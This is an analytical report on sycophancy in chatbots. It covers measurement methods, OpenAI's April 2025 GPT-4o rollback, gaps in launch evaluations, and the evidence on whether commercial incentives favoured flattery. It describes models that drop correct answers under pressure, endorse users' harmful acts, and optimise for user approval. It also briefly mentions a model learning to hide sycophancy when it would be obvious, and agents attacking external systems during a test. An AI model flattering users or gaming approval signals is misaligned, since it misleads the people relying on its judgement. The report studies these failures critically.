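Companies that sell closed models often don't reveal these probabilities. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) estimated firmness by asking the same question 21 times and measuring how often the answers split. It tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories and a set of arithmetic problems. Each trial replayed a question, the model's answer and one scripted line from the user, and a matched control left out the user's line. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it, because models also change their answers unprompted. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used a neutral remark as a control for the same reason, and one partly trained model dropped its assigned verdict 46% of the time after that remark alone.

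Across about 760,000 replays, Huang and Zhang found that which model looked most sycophantic depended on what the user said. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, but a hedged challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose more under the challenge (21.7 points) than under the opinion (13.1). Models ranked similarly across different wordings of an opinion, and across different polite challenges, but the average correlation between the opinion rankings and the challenge rankings was −0.01. So if an old test used opinions and a new one uses challenges, a model's old score is almost no help in judging whether its new score is high.

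When the researchers asked yes/no questions instead, the two rankings came closer together, but pressure also pushed many models towards answering "no" whatever the question was. Answering "no" to "was the action wrong?" is the opposite verdict from answering "no" to "was the action acceptable?", so a test that uses only one phrasing counts part of this shift towards "no" as sycophancy or as resistance to it.

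The choice of questions had a large effect too. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's own answers were most divided, the confident opinion raised its flip rate by 91.7 points, compared with 25.5 across the whole set, so the other stories must have averaged about 23. If a fifth of the stories in a new set were as divided as those ten, the overall score would rise to about 36 without any change in the model.

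The arithmetic problems revealed a more basic flaw in flip rates, which count changed answers without considering whether the first answer was right. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked the problem out again and corrected its mistakes. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and under an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Only Haiku's behaviour is capitulation, but flip rates count both. A version that became better at correcting itself could therefore score as more sycophantic.

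These results have limits. The moral stories are in English and come from one collection, each kind of pressure was a single sentence, and the models ran through their developers' APIs, without the system prompts and memory of a consumer app. When the researchers repeated the main comparison on 80 new stories with reworded pressure sentences, the models still ranked differently under opinions than under challenges, though the difference was smaller.

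### Measures without a right answer, and without people

Many questions on which people want a candid opinion have no correct answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) avoids the need for one by asking each question twice, once with a hint towards an answer and once with a hint away from it. The score, which is computed without a judge model, is the base-10 logarithm of the rate at which the model gives that answer under the first hint divided by the rate under the second, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. If a model says yes 60% of the time when the user leans towards yes and 30% when the user leans towards no, the score is log(60/30), about 0.3. Zero means the hint made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved against it.

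They applied this measure to six models, using 500 prompts from each of three collections. Most scores were positive, and they generally rose with the certainty the user expressed. Adding an instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse, which is another reason to keep instructions fixed when comparing versions.

The SWAY score is very sensitive when one of the rates is close to zero, though. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 on one kind of prompt. With the constant that Bhalla and Gligorić used, that score implies that the model chose the favoured response about 93% of the time when the user leaned towards it and never when the user leaned away. If it had chosen that response for just one of 500 prompts where the user leaned away, the score would have been about 2.7. Anyone using SWAY to look for a return should therefore publish both rates alongside the score.

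None of this shows that people would call the measured behaviour sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues counted five approaches to measuring it: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading words, planting misleading images, and having another model grade the replies. Only one study in their sample used human raters, and those raters assessed the model's overall performance. They recommend narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for researchers who haven't asked people. This matters for recurrence because a developer can lower a score without changing what users notice, or the reverse.

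Some later work has involved people more. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, by psychologists at the University of Toronto, validates its measure with the methods used for psychological questionnaires. Gupta and colleagues had four people grade 48 replies and found that their judge agreed with the majority at least as well as the people agreed with one another. But the graders were checking what answer a reply gave, which is easier to agree on than whether a compliment was excessive.

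### What users notice

In September 2026 a writer for TechRadar tried five ways to elicit sycophancy from ChatGPT on a new account. It rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even after she claimed to have researched neuroscience. It advised her against quitting a secure job to build an app without funding or technical skills, and it didn't accept that AI-generated writing is easy to spot just because she was a technology journalist. But when she said that social media makes people happier, it agreed "with part of that", and when she said the opposite in a new conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes". It also judged her intelligence "clearly above average" from one short conversation, though it added caveats.

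She counted three cases of resistance, two of partial accommodation and none of outright sycophancy. Zero out of five is weak evidence of a low rate, because a chatbot that was sycophantic 45% of the time would still pass all five tests about one time in twenty. She also used a new account with no memory of her, whereas an ordinary user's account might have such a memory. The pattern is more informative than the total: ChatGPT resisted when it could point to a fact or a practical risk, and gave way a little on opinion and praise.

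That may be part of why the Reddit users she read disagreed about whether ChatGPT had improved. Some of them suspected that the flattery had only become harder to detect. Someone who mostly asks factual questions and someone who asks for personal validation could describe the same model differently and both be accurate. Complaints therefore help show where to look for a return, but their number is a poor measure of its size because that number also depends on how many people use the chatbot and what they ask.

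### What noise cannot explain

The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 is hard to attribute to noise. Many people noticed the flattery at about the same time, and they had not all used the same prompts, judge or memory settings. The complaints followed an update, and the behaviour stopped when OpenAI restored the earlier version. A measurement error might coincide with the update or the rollback, but it is unlikely to coincide with both. The reversal isn't a clean experiment, because users knew about the rollback and OpenAI had also edited the system prompt. Still, the rollback and the prompt edit both suggest that the flattery came from something OpenAI changed, not from users' imagination.

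Formal tests can also rule out some kinds of noise. The rise on the MASK benchmark from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is about 3.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance even after accounting for the 21 possible pairs among the seven models Anthropic compared. This rules out sampling error as the cause, but not a difference in test conditions.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited three generations of Google's Gemini models using 8,830 responses to the same set of adversarial prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 for sycophancy and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the generation between them was much more sycophantic. Because the prompts and scale stayed the same, the rise and fall looks real, though the first and last models belong to different size classes and the audit did not follow an announced fix.

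Industry-wide studies are less useful for finding such episodes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted many models' sycophancy by release date and found only a small upward trend since 2024. Chance would produce a trend of that size about 14% of the time. One product's sycophancy could fall and rise again without visibly changing the overall trend.

Noise could still explain the complaints about GPT-6 in October 2026. OpenAI updated the Luna version instead of restoring the previous model, so there was no reversal to observe.

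## Developers' accounts: new reward terms and gaps in testing

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update of April 2025 twice, briefly on 29 April and at length on 2 May. OpenAI believes the update weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, which makes the episode relevant to why fixes fail. The episode was not strictly a recurrence, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier reduction in sycophancy for the update to undo.

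### From candidate changes to rollback

OpenAI said the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It described only the feedback change in any detail. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

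The two accounts differ on whether the thumbs-rating signal was new. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches models, and blamed itself for having "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. In the second, it wrote that the update had introduced the signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing training examples. Willison took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings like this before, which surprised him because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, read it the same way and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. A new signal would help explain why sycophancy jumped in April, but an existing one would do so only if OpenAI had increased its weight.

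OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. In one, reported by VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. By Sunday OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model.

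### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

OpenAI knew directly which changes went into the update, how the tests came out, what its testers reported and when it intervened. Its claims about the cause are inferences, which it called an "early assessment". It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which it did not identify. It also thinks each change "may have played a part" and the thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

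An ablation would test OpenAI's diagnosis by repeating the training with one change removed. OpenAI reported none, which is unsurprising only four days after the rollback began. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would have taken six more training runs, since OpenAI already had the models with none and all of them, and more if the unnamed changes also mattered. A quicker check would have been to score replies from the old and new versions on each reward signal separately. OpenAI published no such scores, but its diagnosis would be supported if the new version did worse on the primary signal and better on thumbs ratings.

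OpenAI's claim that the changes combined to make the model sycophantic has weak support. It based the claim on each change having "looked beneficial individually", but its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, and it mentioned no other test that did. A single change could therefore have made the model sycophantic and still looked beneficial.

Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, so it is also unclear how they would weaken one. A model that remembers a user has more of that user's opinions to agree with, and newer data might change the kinds of conversation used in training, but these are guesses. OpenAI reported only that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases and that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

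Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, instead pointed to the system prompt, saying on X that the version in use at launch had affected the model's behaviour in unintended ways, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI has since ruled out the prompt's line about matching the user's vibe as a cause, though not necessarily the rest of the prompt. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that system prompts were too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. That makes the prompt an unlikely main cause, but the prompt edit and the rollback came a day apart, and nobody has published measurements that separate their effects.

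### How the update passed its tests

The reasons for the launch are better established than the reasons for the behaviour, because OpenAI was describing its own decisions when it explained the launch. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

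No launch test covered sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec said models should avoid it. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model imitates its user, but had not made them part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. So staff had only favourable numbers and a few people's doubts to weigh, and they went with the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

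The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. Learning to please people would itself improve a model's results, so the good result was not independent evidence that the model was sound. Of the checks OpenAI described, only hands-on testing gave any warning.

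Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy evaluations and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. The day before the rollback, he had called it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones (Goldman, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

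The evaluation-priorities explanation only partly fits this failure. It requires the checks to have weakened, but the gap OpenAI described seems to have always existed. A permanent gap can explain why nobody stopped the April update, but not why that update was more sycophantic than earlier ones. There is some evidence that priorities had shifted. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that month, and notes that many of the company's safety researchers had left during the previous year. But neither fact shows that OpenAI had ever checked for flattery and then stopped.

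### Three explanations in one episode

If OpenAI's account is right, an incentive to win approval, a changed mix of rewards and weak evaluation all contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as a new reward term. These ratings encouraged the model to seek approval, because people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. The resulting model then passed checks that did not test for sycophancy.

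The evidence for the three explanations is uneven. The evaluation failure was clearly a cause, because the update would not have launched if staff had acted on the testers' doubts. Establishing this doesn't require retraining a model. It is less clear whether the same update would have stayed at the earlier level of sycophancy without the thumbs signal in the reward mix. OpenAI believes several changes contributed, so removing the signal might only have made the rise smaller. The approval incentive is an ongoing pressure, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

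### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In the second account, OpenAI promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch, with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that volunteers could try a version early
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, including new tests for sycophancy
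- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

All six changes concern testing or communication, and none alters the reward signals that OpenAI had just blamed. In its first account, OpenAI promised better training techniques and a heavy weight on long-term satisfaction, but it did not say in either account whether it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

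The best evidence that OpenAI kept a promise came with GPT-5 in August 2025. By then it was measuring sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests, which it had not done before the April launch. But it still continuously trained GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model answers a question, on signals that included how often people preferred a response. The router also learned from measured correctness, so it did not necessarily favour flattery, but the incentive to win users' approval remained.

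OpenAI's published tests then moved on to other problems. For the October 2025 update, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 had no sycophancy result. Yet OpenAI's announcement of that release, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, advertised "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". The company evidently still cared about excessive agreement, and it may have had an internal score that it didn't publish. It did keep some behavioural tests. The March 2026 system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* continued the deception tests that began with GPT-5.

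This roughly fits the evaluation-priorities explanation, but the pattern appears only in what OpenAI published. GPT-6 Luna is a suggestive case because OpenAI reduced its flattery three weeks after bringing it to ChatGPT in early October 2026. If the launch process still included a sycophancy test, Luna passed it, staff accepted a poor result, or the test didn't cover the kind of flattery that OpenAI later removed.

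### Can a behaviour problem block a launch?

The promise to block launches is harder to check, because the public usually doesn't see a blocked version. In two cases, OpenAI released a model with a known decline in behaviour.

The first is the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test but not in a trial with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.7% of the previous default model's replies on the simulated test complied with policy, compared with 90.1% of Sol's. The share that broke policy therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

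In 2025 OpenAI committed to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B results looked good, so its 2026 decision looks like the same choice again. The later decision did rest on more relevant evidence, because the 2026 comparison counted bad responses, while the 2025 one recorded how much users liked the model. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so a limited trial could miss a real increase in bad responses.

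The second case is the Luna update of 29 October 2026. OpenAI had said that problems including hallucination could block a launch, yet the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced, though fewer than the August model. Its scores also fell on all four versions of HealthBench, by 0.8 points (HealthBench Professional) to 4.4 points (HealthBench Hard), according to figures in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Whether this breaks the promise depends on which earlier version is the baseline and how large a decline is acceptable. Georgetown Law had asked OpenAI in July 2025 what threshold a version must meet. Without one, almost any launch decision would be consistent with the promise.

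OpenAI did introduce a blocking test in 2026, but for a different kind of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. OpenAI added them after its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test. The alignment results that OpenAI highlights for Astra are about respecting security boundaries and staying within the authorized scope of a task. OpenAI can therefore make internal use depend on passing a behavioural test when it considers the risk serious enough, but this test wouldn't necessarily stop a model that flatters people.

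The public record is clearest on OpenAI's promise to communicate. In May 2026 the company announced that it had changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, the kind of small adjustment it had not announced in April 2025. On the day it updated Luna, it also disclosed that error rates had risen.

### How far to trust the account

OpenAI knows more about the episode than anyone else, but it also had reasons to present the error as limited and already corrected. Its admissions that it had no sycophancy test and launched despite testers' doubts are the most credible parts of its account, because they made the company look careless. More caution is appropriate with the claims that suit OpenAI. One is that several good ideas combined badly, which would mean nobody made an obviously bad training decision. Another is that the earlier version was balanced, which would mean the rollback solved the immediate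 problem.

OpenAI's later figures cast doubt on that second point. The GPT-4o version that scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model was the most recent one in August 2025, so it was in use after the rollback. Altman's remark that the last couple of updates were at fault also suggests the trouble started before 25 April. OpenAI has published no score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the rollback removed. If much of it remained, a single new reward signal in April can't be the whole explanation.

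In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentioned the rollback and the prompt edit but neither confirmed nor revised its early assessment of the episode. Eight days before the card appeared, Georgetown Law had complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI answered part of the first complaint by describing the sycophancy reward in the card, but the evidence that the reward worked still came from OpenAI. Georgetown Law also overstated what was known when it wrote that OpenAI had put heavier weights on user satisfaction. OpenAI had disclosed only that it added a signal and that the primary signal lost influence.

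Some outside experts doubted that any quick correction would last. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes in how developers build and train models. Adler warned that a model told not to be sycophantic might instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, similarly argued on X that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was bad at it, and that later models would be better. These were predictions, but using a sycophancy score as a reward does have a related weakness, since training can only discourage what the scorer recognizes.

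Arizona sued OpenAI in October 2026, calling ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and alleging that this was by design, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Jang had said in 2025 that the GPT-4o behaviour was unintentional. OpenAI's two accounts can't settle the disagreement because the company listed usage patterns among the things it measures in A/B tests but never disclosed whether the April update increased usage or whether that influenced the decision to launch.

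## Company documents and user behaviour: was it a commercial choice?

OpenAI's published accounts of the April 2025 update omit its effect on usage. Employees have since told reporters that testers came back to ChatGPT more often with the new version, and plaintiffs now accuse the company of building a flattering chatbot to keep people talking. The commercial explanation depends both on agreeable chatbots attracting users and on what OpenAI's managers knew and why they acted, but there is far more evidence of the first than of the second.

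### What a deliberate trade-off requires

A company has made a deliberate trade-off if the people who approve a release know that the version is more sycophantic, expect this to increase use or revenue, and launch it for that reason. Knowing about the sycophancy isn't enough, because managers may accept it to get a model that is better at mathematics. Wanting more use isn't enough either, because managers may not know what caused a gain in usage.

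Suppose a company tests two versions of a model that do equally well on intelligence and safety, but 41% of testers come back the next day to one and 40% to the other. The company launches the version with 41%. If flattery produced the extra point, the company has selected for flattery without anyone deciding to, and it will probably do so again as long as it chooses by return rate. Companies have reason to care about gains this small, since one percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 was 8 million people.

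A company with no interest in usage might have launched the other version, so the usage figure is a cause of the launch whether or not anyone knew about the flattery. The remedy, however, depends on what managers knew. Managers who had not noticed the flattery could learn of it from a sycophancy score and reject the version before release, but those who had already accepted it would learn nothing from the score. A return of sycophancy is therefore better evidence of a deliberate choice if it happens after the company has begun to measure sycophancy and the managers have seen the result.

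### Inside the April 2025 launch

The fullest account of the decision is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's (2025) *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were used to judging the company by its research, didn't understand why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

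For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said people in the trial liked its answers better and more of them returned each day. OpenAI launched HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

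If these employees are right, managers had reason to expect more use. What they knew is less certain. OpenAI's account mentions testers' unease, while the employees describe a team that had identified the problem by name. Even so, the decision-makers may have taken the warning as a matter of taste. The company did know the general danger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, recalled a debate over Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that ran on OpenAI's technology until the companies parted ways. She said some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

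The reason for the launch is the hardest part to establish. HH had also done well on intelligence and safety, so managers could have wanted it for several reasons, and none of the people interviewed describes anyone arguing for flattery because it raised usage. OpenAI also gave up the gain in usage within days, when its most vocal users objected. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who examined HH concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked, which is a more specific explanation than OpenAI has given publicly. Such an error is more likely if the company was optimising a metric than if it had set out to flatter.

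The rollback involved a clearer choice. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although Altman had just written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Managers therefore knowingly left hundreds of millions of people with a sycophantic model. The reported reason was capability, not usage, because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The decision also helps explain why GPT-4o still scored so much worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's sycophancy test that August.

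Summaries of the investigation sometimes claim more than the original. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI turned a dial that increased usage, and that it inadvertently destabilised some users. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "effectively turned a dial" in order to drive up its user return figures, which presents the increase as the purpose of the change and not just an effect.

### The backlash against GPT-5

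GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. By OpenAI's measurements it was much less sycophantic, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

Of all OpenAI's known decisions, the restoration of GPT-4o comes closest to a deliberate trade-off. The company had just published sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it knew GPT-4o was more sycophantic. It still restored the model for paying subscribers after complaints from customers it could lose. The revenue motive is an inference, since OpenAI may also have wanted to spare people from abruptly losing a model they relied on, and may have limited access to subscribers because running an old model for everyone would cost more.

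Restoring GPT-4o showed that OpenAI would supply a more sycophantic model on request, even after measuring the difference. But it doesn't explain why sycophancy returns in new models, because GPT-4o was an old model with a known fault, subscribers had to select it, and everyone else still got GPT-5.

The warmer GPT-5 is a harder case. OpenAI had an obvious business reason to please people who disliked the model, but if its tests were sound, it made the model friendlier without making it more sycophantic. It published no figures from those tests, and the *Nature* study of models trained for warmth gives some reason to doubt the result.

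In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon pick a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly. The same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

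No other reported document comes as close to showing a commercial motive, because Turley tied a business problem to how people perceived the safer model. As reported, however, neither the message nor the memo included a request for a more agreeable model, and a company can also raise usage with faster answers or better features. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the following month, but without a published sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's, outsiders cannot tell whether the company accepted more sycophancy to get the growth it wanted.

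OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Tom's Hardware presents this as part of the company's effort against sycophancy, and notes that the retirement followed a *Wall Street Journal* report linking long conversations with GPT-4o to seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The report did not establish that the chatbot caused any of them, but at least 13 lawsuits followed. GPT-4o had helped to keep subscribers, but it had become a legal risk, so concern for users and commercial interest both favoured retiring it. The retirement is therefore weak evidence about which one motivated the company.

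### Do people want a sycophantic chatbot?

OpenAI's return figures are private, but the Stanford study that appeared in *Science* in March 2026 measured something similar in public. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 11,587 prompts of three types:

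- 3,027 general requests for advice, on which people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they had
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The models endorsed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones, and their rate on general advice was 48% higher than people's. The study's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points, which is larger than a proportional increase of 49% would be.

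The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

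Sycophancy changed how people judged themselves. In the live chats, participants who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

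Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and reported 6% to 9% more trust in it. In the live chats, their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions rose by 0.61 points, or about 13%.

This is good evidence of demand, with some limits. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they recorded whether people intended to return after a single session, not whether they did. Their comparison was also between endorsement and disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. Part of the 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off, which a candid but tactful chatbot could avoid. The reported A/B result for HH is better evidence of actual behaviour, although OpenAI hasn't published its size and HH may have attracted people for other reasons too.

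Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", whereas ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the open flattery of April 2025. People seem to like agreement when it looks like impartial judgement and resent it when they recognise it as flattery. A company that cared only about usage would therefore have reason to remove the compliments and keep the quieter validation. There is no evidence that any developer has done this on purpose, but one that responds mainly to complaints could do it unintentionally.

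Endorsement had a significant effect on quality ratings and on the wish to return, but a friendly tone had none of its own. A single reply can't show whether this also holds for people with a long attachment to a chatbot. If it does, some of those who called GPT-5 cold may have missed being agreed with more than they missed the tone, and making GPT-5 sound warmer would not have satisfied them.

None of this shows what any company intended. The researchers controlled the models in their experiments and had no access to companies' launch decisions. They argue that developers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy", but incentives don't prove that anyone acted on them. The study is more relevant to what developers could have known. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version as a preprint in October 2025, the month of Turley's message, and it reported the same preference among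 1,604 people.

### An internal document on relationship advice

An OpenAI employee later gave Hill an internal document about ChatGPT's advice, and she wrote about it on 29 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those, or roughly one conversation in fourteen, are about conflicts with other people.

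The company's model behaviour team had found that ChatGPT's advice could make relationships worse. The chatbot could heighten users' emotions, began its analysis before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again. These faults only partly overlap with sycophancy. A firm prediction that a partner won't come back is overconfident but hardly flattering. Giving advice without enough context is closer to sycophancy because, as Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* points out, the chatbot may end up confirming an interpretation that rests only on the user's side of the story.

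The document is strong evidence that people inside OpenAI knew about the problem. It also indicates how much is at stake commercially, since a large part of ChatGPT use concerns interpersonal conflict, where Cheng and colleagues found that agreement appeals to people. But the reported contents list faults without comparing them with usage or revenue, and staff who write such a list may be trying to get the faults fixed.

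OpenAI's response is consistent with that reading. A spokeswoman told the *Times* that the company had worked with mental health experts on an evaluation of how new versions of ChatGPT answer difficult relationship questions. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* describes MentalHealthBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 with the help of more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries. The test checks, among other things, whether the chatbot asks for enough information. If OpenAI launches a model that does badly on such a test, its managers can no longer claim they didn't know about the problem.

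### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs claim much more than the company documents show. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and to make itself an irreplaceable confidant. Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* summarises another case, part of a coordinated proceeding in California, in which the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong use with follow-up questions and to respond with affection and flattery.

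Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and they want to recover profits they say the company made from young users who came to harm. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a reckless pursuit of profit.

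No court has upheld these accusations. A state could also win without proving the commercial motive, because the suits rely on consumer protection law and a court could find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety whatever made the chatbot agreeable. OpenAI's defence so far has mostly concerned other points. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, it denied responsibility, saying he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. In reply to the states, a spokesman cited protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

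The lawsuits could still produce decisive evidence, because each side in an American civil suit can demand relevant documents from the other. Messages about the choice of HH would show whether the people who approved it knew what they were approving. No internal OpenAI document on that decision appears to have become public through a court so far.

### Evidence against a deliberate choice

OpenAI denies that it pursues use regardless of the consequences and calls its goal "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That measure is reasonable for many products, but it can't distinguish a useful chatbot from one that people have come to depend on. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those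 who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's releases support its defence better than its statements do. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and users liked it less, whereas a company that cared only about approval would have chosen the opposite. The update to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 cut flattery for users of the free and cheapest plans, where a company focused on growth would presumably want people to feel most welcome. These releases rule out the crudest version of the commercial explanation, in which managers always want more sycophancy, but a company could still reduce sycophancy after a scandal to protect its reputation and let it return when growth slows to gain users. Almost any release would fit that account, so it is testable only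 if it predicts when managers will put growth first and when they will put reputation first.

Cortés-Rello told Expansión that no evidence shows the behaviour was designed for engagement, which is a fair description of the public record. But his own explanation, the training data, addresses only where the behaviour came from. Managers could still notice behaviour that nobody designed and decide to tolerate it. Nearly all the relevant records are also private, so the lack of public evidence supports OpenAI less than it would if outsiders could see them.

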